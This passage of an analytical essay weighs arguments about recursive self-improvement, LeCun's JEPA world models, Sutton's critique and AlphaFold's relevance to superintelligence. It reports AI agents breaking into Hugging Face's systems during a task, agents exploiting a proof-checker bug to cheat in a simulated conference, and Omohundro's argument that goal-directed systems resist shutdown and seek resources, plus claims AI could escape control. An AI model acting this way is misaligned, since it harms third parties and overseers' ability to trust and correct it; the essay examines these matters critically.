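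It is also unclear how much the missing judgement matters, since nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes most past gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms to many small changes, and few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind language models. If that continues, agents that can only improve a metric they are given could still greatly speed up the field.

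### An estimate of r

Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's "unquestionably". Better machines might find that new ideas are running out, or that they lack some other input, such as chips for experiments. The economists ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding people and computers. (It can accelerate without meeting this condition, for as long as the company keeps adding them.)

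They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and follow one extra point around the loop:

1. The extra point makes research more productive by some fraction e.
2. More research makes algorithms more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% rise in the first should eventually bring a 1% rise in the second.
3. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. In past data, each 1% gain in efficiency is worth about 0.065 points.

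Multiplying the steps gives r = e × 1 × 6.5. For r to reach 1, e would have to be about 15%, meaning that each new point makes research about 15% more productive.

To estimate e, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. That puts r at roughly 0.6, which is enough to more than double each gain but not to sustain an acceleration. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold speed-up over those 16 points.

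The result depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham's team thinks the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, one estimate they cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. Putting these figures through the same formula gives quite different values of r:

| | AI makes staff 2 times as productive | AI makes staff 4 times as productive |
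|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency triples each year** | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Efficiency grows tenfold each year** | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The bottom right cell is above the threshold, but it is probably too high, because it combines the two most generous figures and research effort has lately grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Still, the table is a good reason not to treat 0.6 as settled. Cunningham and colleagues say that e has been rising and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

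Even if r is above 1, it might not stay there. Some improvements are limited in size. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Others help only very large models. In an extreme version of this problem, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect until the company has more chips.

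An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop depends on AI that is good at improving algorithms, and would continue even if that AI improved at little else. Cunningham's team considers a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expects more progress on tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and software. The result might be AI that is far better than humans in a few fields, which would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence because that requires superiority in "virtually all domains". But the team adds that a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn efficiently on the job, which could quickly make the progress broad.

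### "In the singularity"

In July 2026 Altman said that we are in the singularity. Musk had said much the same a few weeks earlier, and in May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said humanity was in its "foothills", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. The magazine describes the singularity as the point where AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word.

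By The Week's definition, the best evidence against Altman's claim comes from his own company, OpenAI. It wrote in a September post that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They had recently paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.

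Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected this whole account. They argued that a model doesn't improve itself as people use it, because its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, are frozen once training ends. People also start each new training run. And they said there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. In their view, fluent text leads people to see a mind at work, and so to mistake the Hugging Face break-in, a security failure at OpenAI, for an awakening.

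They are right about the break-in, and their point about the ladder is a sound objection to Wang's argument from the Riemann proof. It is a weaker objection to recursive self-improvement, which requires improvement in only one ability. A system could be very bad at folding laundry and still write better training code every month.

Having a person start the training run matters for control, because that person can refuse, but it has little effect on the strength of the feedback. If AI had designed the new model, written its code and prepared its data, waiting an afternoon for human approval would barely lengthen a round of several months.

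### Do frozen weights matter?

Frozen weights would be a decisive objection if the thing that improves had to be a single model. But in the loop that Cunningham's team describes, each model helps to make the next. A person's genes don't change with experience either, and yet the species evolved. Genewein and colleagues build on this comparison and distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement:

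- Genetic improvement, in which AI produces better code and designs for the next system, including its chips.
- Memetic improvement, named after the spread of ideas in a culture, in which AI produces tools, proofs and other data that later systems can use or train on.
- Cooperative improvement, in which AI systems specialise, and the resources this saves pay for more systems and further specialisation.

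None of these requires a model to alter its own weights while working. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, shows how the memetic kind can work. Its network suggests promising moves, and a search explores where they lead. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions, so the program trains the network to imitate the search. The improved network then guides a better search. Repeating this took AlphaZero from random to superhuman play without any change to its basic design.

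Engineers can train language models in a similar way wherever a checker can confirm the answers, as with the ARC puzzles, but no checker can reliably grade a research project. Kirgis found that AI reviewers recognised many of the flaws that the agents couldn't fix in their papers, so such reviews might serve as a reward in training. Both papers were bad, however, so nobody knows whether the strictest reviewers would have recognised a good one.

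So freezing the weights slows the loop but doesn't break it. What an agent learns on a project can't enter the weights until the next training run, and much of it never does, because nobody recorded it or because it belongs to a customer. In a Business Insider interview quoted by The Week, Bostrom says he sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but that AI still lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends and retain what it learns. He compares working with current AI to working with a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

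That could explain some of OpenAI's figures. A human intern who needs help with a long task this week will probably need less help with a similar one next month. A model needs the same help again unless someone writes the lesson down and puts it into the next prompt. Agents can keep notes and search them, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed how much difference a better memory makes. But notes work best for facts and procedures that can be put into words. Whether notes can pass on the judgement that Kirgis's agents lacked is much less clear, since researchers usually acquire it over years of failed projects.

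### From AGI to ASI

In their report, Genewein, Shane Legg and colleagues assume that AGI exists and consider how AI might advance from there to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as more capable than large organisations of people. Recursive improvement is one of the four routes they discuss. The others are further scaling, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AGI systems that together achieve what none could alone. AI could follow several of these routes at once.

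Scaling is the only route to superintelligence with past data to extrapolate from. It might not require smarter models, since millions of human-level systems working much faster than people could together amount to a superintelligence. New algorithms could produce systems quite unlike today's language models, so superintelligence need not be generative AI. The report finds fairly broad agreement that the basic combination of pretraining, fine-tuning and tools won't even reach AGI without additions such as continual learning.

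It also lists seven obstacles, and for each one something that might offset it:

| Obstacle | The worry | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | good training data runs out | simulations, and data that models produce through practice |
| Money and resources | scaling demands more chips, energy and investment than the world can supply | income from AI and more efficient methods |
| Limits of the method | large pretrained networks can't reach AGI | new designs, perhaps found with AI's help |
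| Harder research | people make the easy discoveries first | far more artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | learning from raw observation, or large groups of models |
| Evaluation | nobody can grade superhuman work quickly and reliably | automated tests, or open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | accidents or public anger lead to limits on AI | economic and military competition |

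In response to the objection that research gets harder over time, the report cites an estimate that keeping up the steady improvement of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. But if the computing available to AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This answers the objection well for the thinking involved in research, but less well for experiments, which artificial researchers would still have to run and wait for.

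The worry about abstraction is harder to assess. Genewein and colleagues ask what a language model would do if its training data contained as many words as today's but only science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. That seems right, but no single person of that time could have done it either. Developing the theory took centuries of observation and argument, which the model in the thought experiment would not have.

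Evaluation is probably the most immediate obstacle to recursive improvement, which depends on knowing whether each change made the system better. The report describes a recent experiment in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. Tests of AI research are less strict than proof checkers, so they will probably have many such flaws.

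OpenAI's records from the summer give an early indication of how a deliberate slowdown might work. When the company shut down and then restricted its training service in July, computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply. In August it placed extra security restrictions on one model, Astra, because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

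## Yann LeCun's case for a different kind of AI

Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong thing to improve. If he is right, speeding up research on them won't lead to superintelligence. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to found a company. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported in July that LeCun still considered language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence.

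In his talks, LeCun bases his case partly on a comparison between the data used to train a language model and the data a four-year-old has taken in through sight. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes. A large model is trained on roughly the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

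The byte count is weak support for this. Most of what the eye takes in is repetitive, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next, and children born blind still grow up intelligent. LeCun's better argument is about content, because people rarely write down what everyone learns by handling things, such as what happens when a full cup tips.

### Predicting a summary of what comes next

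Predicting video, the obvious remedy, differs from predicting text because there are far more possible outcomes. A language model can give a probability to each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, but a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has about 10^473,000 possible versions. A model that must produce a single image minimises its average error by blurring the possibilities together, so a pedestrian who might step left or right becomes a smear in the middle. LeCun's company, in a statement reposted as Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), grants that generative training has been "astonishingly successful" for language but says it works badly on such unpredictable data.

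LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder, E, turns each observation into a list of numbers called an embedding, which summarises it. A predictor, P, takes the current embedding and an action and estimates the next embedding. Training reduces the distance

‖P(E(now), action) − E(next)‖.

The system doesn't have to draw the next image, so it can ignore whatever it can't predict. It can track a moving ball without working out where every leaf on a tree will be. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, but the contrast is loose, because language models also learn by predicting, though they predict different things. A JEPA produces no text or pictures, so it isn't generative AI. If one worked across most domains, it would be the first general system that isn't generative.

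If the encoder gives every observation the same embedding, the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) explains that researchers prevent this "collapse" by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the embeddings informative. Another method takes the prediction targets from a second encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first instead of being trained directly.

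In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, used the second method. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by removing patches from each clip and having a predictor supply the embeddings of the missing parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, along with a record of the gripper's movements. The clips had no labels for the task or for whether the robot had succeeded.

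To make a robot do something, the system plans as follows:

1. A person supplies a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. The encoder computes embeddings for the photograph and for the current view from the camera.
2. The program draws several hundred possible movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the embedding that each movement would lead to.
4. The program keeps the movements whose results come closest to the goal, draws new ones near them, and repeats this for ten rounds.
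5. The robot makes the chosen movement, the camera takes another picture, and planning starts again.

### What the robots managed

Assran and colleagues tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
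| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, though twenty trials is a small sample. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, which may be luck. The researchers also helped it with the longer task by giving it two extra photographs of intermediate stages. They had tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked.

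The more direct test of LeCun's idea compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action and never succeeded at picking up and placing an object, whereas V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) puts the speed advantage at about 15 times, but V-JEPA 2 also evaluated ten times as many possible movements per action, so it was about 150 times faster per movement. Assran's team had adapted Cosmos themselves, however, and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it, so the comparison may favor their own system.

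Planning further ahead is harder. In January 2026, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* described such planners' performance as "promising yet still limited". In *H-JEPA*, another paper LeCun co-wrote, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) stack several models, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top model plans a rough route, and its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next model down. In a simulated maze crossed by a four-legged "ant", using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computing used for planning. The upper levels retained the ant's position but discarded the posture of its legs, without being explicitly trained to do so.

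A fourth level lowered the success rate to 63%, and even three levels did badly on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. These are real advances in robotics, but the systems are much further from human-level intelligence than the language models LeCun has dismissed, which can at least attempt most intellectual tasks. His case therefore rests mainly on his arguments against language models, since his own method has yet to show comparable breadth.

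The two methods may end up being used together. Assran and colleagues also connected their video encoder to a language model, and the combination scored 84% on a test of questions about videos. A world model can also be generative. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), PAN 2, which a university in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts changes in an internal representation and then turns them into video, so that people can check the prediction against what really happens.

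Fortune (2025) reported in December that LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), was seeking €500 million. By March it had raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It then had about a dozen employees in Paris, New York, Singapore and Montreal, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. LeCun chairs the board, and Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the health technology company Nabla, is chief executive. LeCun has said that AMI's prototypes have "some level of common sense". A valuation that large for a dozen people reflects his reputation and investors' wish to hedge their bets on language models, so it isn't evidence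 that the method works.

### The argument from compounding errors

LeCun's best-known objection to language models is a short piece of algebra that he has shown on slides since 2023. Each token that a language model writes has some chance, e, of taking the answer off course. If the errors are independent and none can be undone, the chance that an answer of n steps is right is

(1 − e)^n.

With a 1% error rate per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and 1,000 steps succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Lowering the error rate only delays the decline, so LeCun concludes that the method can't be fixed without a major redesign.

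The algebra is correct, but like the similar calculation for the Tower of Hanoi, it assumes that the first mistake is fatal. Suppose instead that the system notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. The chance of success is then (1 − e(1 − c))^n, and with e still at 1% the results look quite different:

| Share of mistakes repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
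| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

The decline is still exponential, but repairing 99% of mistakes lets the system take a hundred times as many steps before its chance of success falls by the same amount. A reliable checker can eliminate the decline. If a program tests the 100 steps in ten blocks of ten and has the system redo any block that fails, each attempt at a block passes about 90% of the time. The system then always completes the task eventually, in about 111 steps on average. Without the intermediate checks, it would have to repeat the whole task until every step was right, which would take about 273 steps on average.

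The first Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at 17 million lines, is an extreme example. If Claude and Alpöge had made one mistake per million lines and corrected none, the chance of a file without mistakes would have been about one in 24 million. But Lean rejects faulty lines, and the authors can then rewrite them.

LeCun's argument still applies where mistakes are hard to notice or undo. A model that misinterprets a question may repeat the error when it checks its answer, so a second look catches few of these mistakes. An agent that has sent a confidential file to the wrong person can't take it back. These are serious problems for a system working on its own for days, but they depend on the task and the quality of the checks, not on whether the system produces its output one token at a time.

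World models also accumulate errors, so if compounding errors made language models unworkable, they would make JEPA planners unworkable too. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that their model's predictions get less accurate the further ahead they extend, because each one builds on the last. Their system therefore observes the scene again after every movement and makes a new plan. A coding agent does much the same when it runs a test, reads the error message and changes the program. Zhang's stacked models instead take fewer, longer steps. With a 1% chance of error per step, cutting 100 steps to 25 would raise the chance of success from 37% to 78%, provided that the longer steps were no less reliable.

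### Sutton on imitation and experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has a different objection. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it does something. Animals learn the consequences of their actions by acting, seeing the result and adjusting. In Sutton's view, a model that imitates text has no goal beyond predicting the next piece of it, so nothing would make one answer better than another. The model learns from what people did, but it can't find out what would have happened if they had done something else.

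This is a fair description of pretraining, but laboratories now also train their models by reinforcement learning, Sutton's own subject. A model that is rewarded only when the checker accepts its proof is learning from the results of its own actions. Starting from imitation need not hold a system back, either. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go players' moves, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

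The reply answers only part of Sutton's objection. He wants a system that keeps learning from its ordinary work, while the laboratories train their models beforehand, on tasks that engineers have chosen and a program can grade. The objection has therefore narrowed from "these models only imitate" to "these models stop learning when training stops", which is the problem of continual learning again. This limitation is also less clearly inherent in the method. Engineers could in principle update a model's weights as it works, though they would have to stop it from forgetting old skills or learning bad habits from its users.

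### A dead end for one method

Many others share LeCun and Sutton's doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

The survey question was about a method and mentioned no date, so that figure doesn't show that experts think AGI is far away, although newspapers often cite it as evidence that they do. Someone who expected a new method next year could have answered "very unlikely". The meaning of "current approaches" has also changed since early 2025, when they included much less reinforcement learning and far weaker agents. Nobody knows how many of the 475 would regard those additions as scaling. In a newer survey, the Forecasting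 Research Institute asked when AGI would arrive but didn't specify a method.

Suppose someone gives language models a 20% chance of leading to superintelligence within ten years, and gives other designs a 10% chance if language models fail. The total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. If LeCun persuades this person that language models have no chance, the total falls to 10%. That drop should matter to anyone whose forecast relies on METR's chart, but few people would accept a 10% risk from a bridge or a medicine. The 10% might even rise, because the money and researchers now devoted to language models would go to other designs. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, attribute the dominance of today's generative tools to particular business and political choices that could have been different.

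In 2024 LeCun said that it would take years, if not a decade, to get every part of his plan working. On that schedule, human-level AI could arrive well before the median date in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. He doubts the warnings about danger as well as the promise of language models. In November, NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quoted him accusing Anthropic's chief executive of "hyping the dangers" to get open models banned. Other people hold one of these opinions without the other.

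The clearest example is Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and also expects language models to fall short of superintelligence. But he thinks that researchers will eventually discover learning methods more like the brain's, and that a system built on them could go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. It might also need little computing power, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. He would not be reassured if language models failed, because the dangerous kind of AI would then arrive with less warning. Sutton has a similar view, though he is not afraid. In the interview in which he dismissed language models, he also said that AI would inevitably succeed humanity.

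The main arguments for the danger of superintelligence predate today's language models and so don't mention them. Steve Omohundro published *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, nine years before Google researchers introduced the transformer. He argued that a system that chooses actions by their expected results will usually resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it can't reach the goal if it is off. It will usually also seek resources, because they help with almost any goal. His example was a robot whose only goal was to win at chess. Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014, adding that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. He also discussed routes to superintelligence that involve no machine learning, such as copying a human brain in software.

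Critics were answering Bostrom long before ChatGPT. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) conceded that AI raises problems nobody can yet solve, but distinguished those we can reasonably expect to solve from those we can't. *Superintelligence FAQ* dates from around the same time. Its editor's note warns that it omits modern systems like GPT-4 but still recommends it as an introduction.

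Omohundro's argument requires a system that plans towards a goal. A model that only continues text may not qualify, but LeCun's planner clearly does, because it searches for the actions that bring the predicted future closest to a target. LeCun thinks that planning towards a target makes the system safer, since engineers write the target and can add constraints. The Singapore Economic Development Board quotes him as saying that such systems will be "more controllable". That may be true of a robot arm, but the arm's goal is a photograph, so the planner doesn't penalize a plan that breaks a vase outside the frame. Byrnes made a general version of this objection to LeCun's 2022 proposal, which would give a machine built-in drives but doesn't explain how to write drives that would reliably make it treat people well.

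### Kaplan and Miotti

An exchange in the online magazine Persuasion shows how easily people confuse the two questions. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, opens *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) with Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to break into classified systems, then argues that superintelligent AI would escape human control. The article never uses the word "generative". Jerry Kaplan of Stanford, who wrote a book on generative AI, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He restates Miotti's case as the claim that "large-scale Generative AI systems, like ChatGPT and Claude" are about to turn into runaway superintelligence.

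The restatement is defensible, given Miotti's opening example and his focus on the leading companies, but it changes what a critic has to show. Kaplan argues, for example, that a superintelligent AI would sit and wait for instructions, "just as it was designed to do". That describes a chatbot, but the dispute is about whether it describes every possible superintelligence, and an engineer could design one to act differently. Kaplan also says that self-driving cars, which could prevent most road deaths, rely on "precisely the technology that the doomers rail against". But Miotti objects to superintelligence, which self-driving cars don't need.

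Some of Kaplan's arguments do apply to AI of any kind. He says that self-improvement can't go on for ever, because every process reaches a limit. His example is a web browser that he speeds up from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second. He is right that it can never deliver a page before the user asks for it, but by then it is already a hundred times as fast as it was. Superintelligence requires only that the limit on AI's improvement be well above human ability, and the browser example doesn't show where that limit is.

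Kaplan's other example supports the people he is criticising. He points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they were pursuing an assigned task and had no goals of their own. Omohundro's chess robot has no goals of its own either, and he worried that a machine would do harm while pursuing the goal people gave it. Breaking into another company's systems to do well on a test is a small example of that. Kaplan is right that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the agents to attempt advanced attacks, so the incident shows little about how a system would behave under normal conditions.

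Miotti's proposal also depends on what kind of AI is coming. He wants governments to enforce the ban by tracking advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and by watching for giant data centres from space. This would work best if superintelligence came from the present method, which uses enormous training runs. Miotti warns that within a few years better algorithms and chips could make the necessary computing too small to monitor. Kaplan objects that a data centre seen from space might be streaming films. Byrnes's view raises a harder problem for the treaty, because the AI he fears might not need a data centre.

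## AlphaFold and other systems that beat experts at one thing

In the remark about self-driving cars, Kaplan treats AI as a single technology, and people often talk about AI in science the same way. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. Whether its success is a sign of superintelligence depends largely on what AlphaFold has in common with systems that can do many things.

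### From a string of letters to a shape

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years, and by 2021 biologists had measured the shapes of about 100,000 distinct proteins out of billions of known sequences. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis estimates that an average protein has roughly 10^300 possible shapes, far too many for a computer to try them all.

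Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe how AlphaFold 2 gets from the string to the shape:

1. A search program finds similar sequences in databases, many of them from other species, and lines them up. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a change at one often goes with a change at the other, so positions that vary together are probably close together.
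2. The network builds one table from these sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions. It passes information between the two through 48 blocks of layers. Some layers work on triangles of positions, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.
3. A second part of the network starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and turns each one until together they form a shape.
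4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times. It then outputs the coordinates of the atoms, with an estimate of how reliable each part is.

DeepMind trained the network on protein shapes that biologists had published by April 2018. It also used a first version to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences, then trained a new network on both the measured shapes and the most confident predictions. Listgarten (2024), in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT*, points out that this brought in new information, even though the added shapes were only predictions, because the sequences were real.

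The test was CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4. The next best method's median error was 2.8. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the contest, called the result "an astonishing breakthrough" in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on some 3,000 newly published proteins that had no close match in its training data. But it did much worse when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, or when a protein's shape depended mostly on other proteins attached to it.

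| | AlphaFold 2 | The language model in a frontier system |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | measured protein shapes and protein sequences | trillions of tokens of text, then practice on checkable problems |
| **Output** | positions of atoms | text, code and commands to other programs |
| **Breadth** | one task | most tasks that people can put into words |
| **Checking** | compare with a measured shape | exact for formal proofs, and often a matter of opinion elsewhere |

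### Learning without human examples

AlphaFold depends on decades of laboratory work, and a language model depends on what people have written. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, needed neither. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no human games at all. Its network takes a position and produces p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Once a game has ended with result z, training reduces

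(z − v)² − π · log p,

where π records how often the search explored each move. (The full formula has another term that keeps the network's weights small.) The first part penalises bad forecasts of the result, and the second trains the network to imitate the search.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The fully trained version won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by making better choices about which moves to consider.

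*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong. "General" here means that one method learned chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a method that works on many kinds of data from a system that learns as flexibly as people do. AGI requires the second, and a general method can produce many narrow systems without producing a general one.

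AlphaZero is a counterexample to the idea that AI can't surpass people because it learns from them. That limit applies, at most, to systems that learn only from human material. But most problems lack the perfect simulator and indisputable score that AlphaZero had.

Researchers disagree about how many problems suit systems like AlphaFold. Hassabis looks for problems with a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear quantity to maximise, and he thinks that "a lot of problems fit that description". Listgarten explains AlphaFold's success in much the same terms but thinks very few problems in science fit them. She argues that protein structure was arguably the only problem in biology that DeepMind could have tackled so successfully, and cites an estimate that replacing the archive of measured protein structures would cost about $20 billion. Still, people can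 make a problem suitable. Mathematicians spent years building Lean's library before anyone could use it to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### A specialist that generates

AlphaFold 2 predicts one shape for a protein sequence, so most people wouldn't call it generative AI. AlphaFold 3 is harder to classify because it builds the shape using a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). During training, the program adds random noise to the true positions of the atoms, and the network learns to recover them. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, so different starting noise can lead to different shapes.

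The new method also brought a familiar fault of generative AI. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the model tended to generate a neat and plausible one for them, which Abramson's team calls hallucination. They greatly reduced it by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data. Those predictions usually showed such stretches as long, loose loops.

In the table near the start, AlphaFold 2 belongs with Deep Blue among the narrow, non-generative systems, and AlphaFold 3 belongs with DALL-E 2 among the narrow, generative ones. Becoming generative brought AlphaFold no closer to superintelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do and in how many fields, so whether a system is narrow or general matters much more than whether it is generative. AlphaFold 3 is somewhat broader than AlphaFold 2 because it also handles DNA, RNA and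 small molecules such as drugs. It beat strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories tested, but every category was still about the structure of molecules.

### Who borrows AlphaFold's success

Prominent people cite AlphaFold in support of much wider hopes, though usually more carefully than their audiences do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*, reports that in February 2026 Hassabis predicted a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 or 15 years and pointed to AlphaFold as the proof of concept. Taken literally, his claim is that AI has solved one great scientific problem and will solve others, and this needn't involve chatbots. But the same article covers Google's Gemini models and its image generator, so a reader could easily conclude that they are part of the same run of successes as AlphaFold.

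In his conversation with Manyika, a senior Google executive, Hassabis says that AlphaFold shows how much of nature has patterns that a neural network can learn. He also says that foundation models, the large general models such as Gemini, will "form the backbone" of any future AGI, but he doesn't present AlphaFold as evidence for this. He says that today's systems are not close to AGI.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei relies even less on AlphaFold. He says that it reduced biologists' scepticism about AI, but his argument is about a "virtual biologist", probably similar in form to a language model, that designs and directs experiments, rather than a tool for analysing data. Sloan (2025), in *Clarity*, says that Amodei imagines "Claude-alikes, not AlphaFold-alikes". Sloan agrees that there is plenty of "stolen valor", in which people present the success of a special-purpose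 program as a triumph for AI in general, but he denies that the most serious advocates of AI science make this mistake. He is right about Amodei, whose argument would be just as strong without AlphaFold.

The confusion is plainer when people ask Listgarten whether ChatGPT's success means that language models are about to solve science, or whether AlphaFold 2 suggests that AI's potential in science is "limitless". She answers no to both, because new knowledge needs data that scientists have yet to collect by running experiments. Amodei also lists missing data as an obstacle, but thinks that many discoveries are held up by the lack of an idea instead. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If Amodei is right, a machine that produced good ideas could speed up biology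 a great deal. AlphaFold is not evidence that such a machine is near, because people chose the problem and defined what would count as a solution.

### A world with only the word "vehicle"

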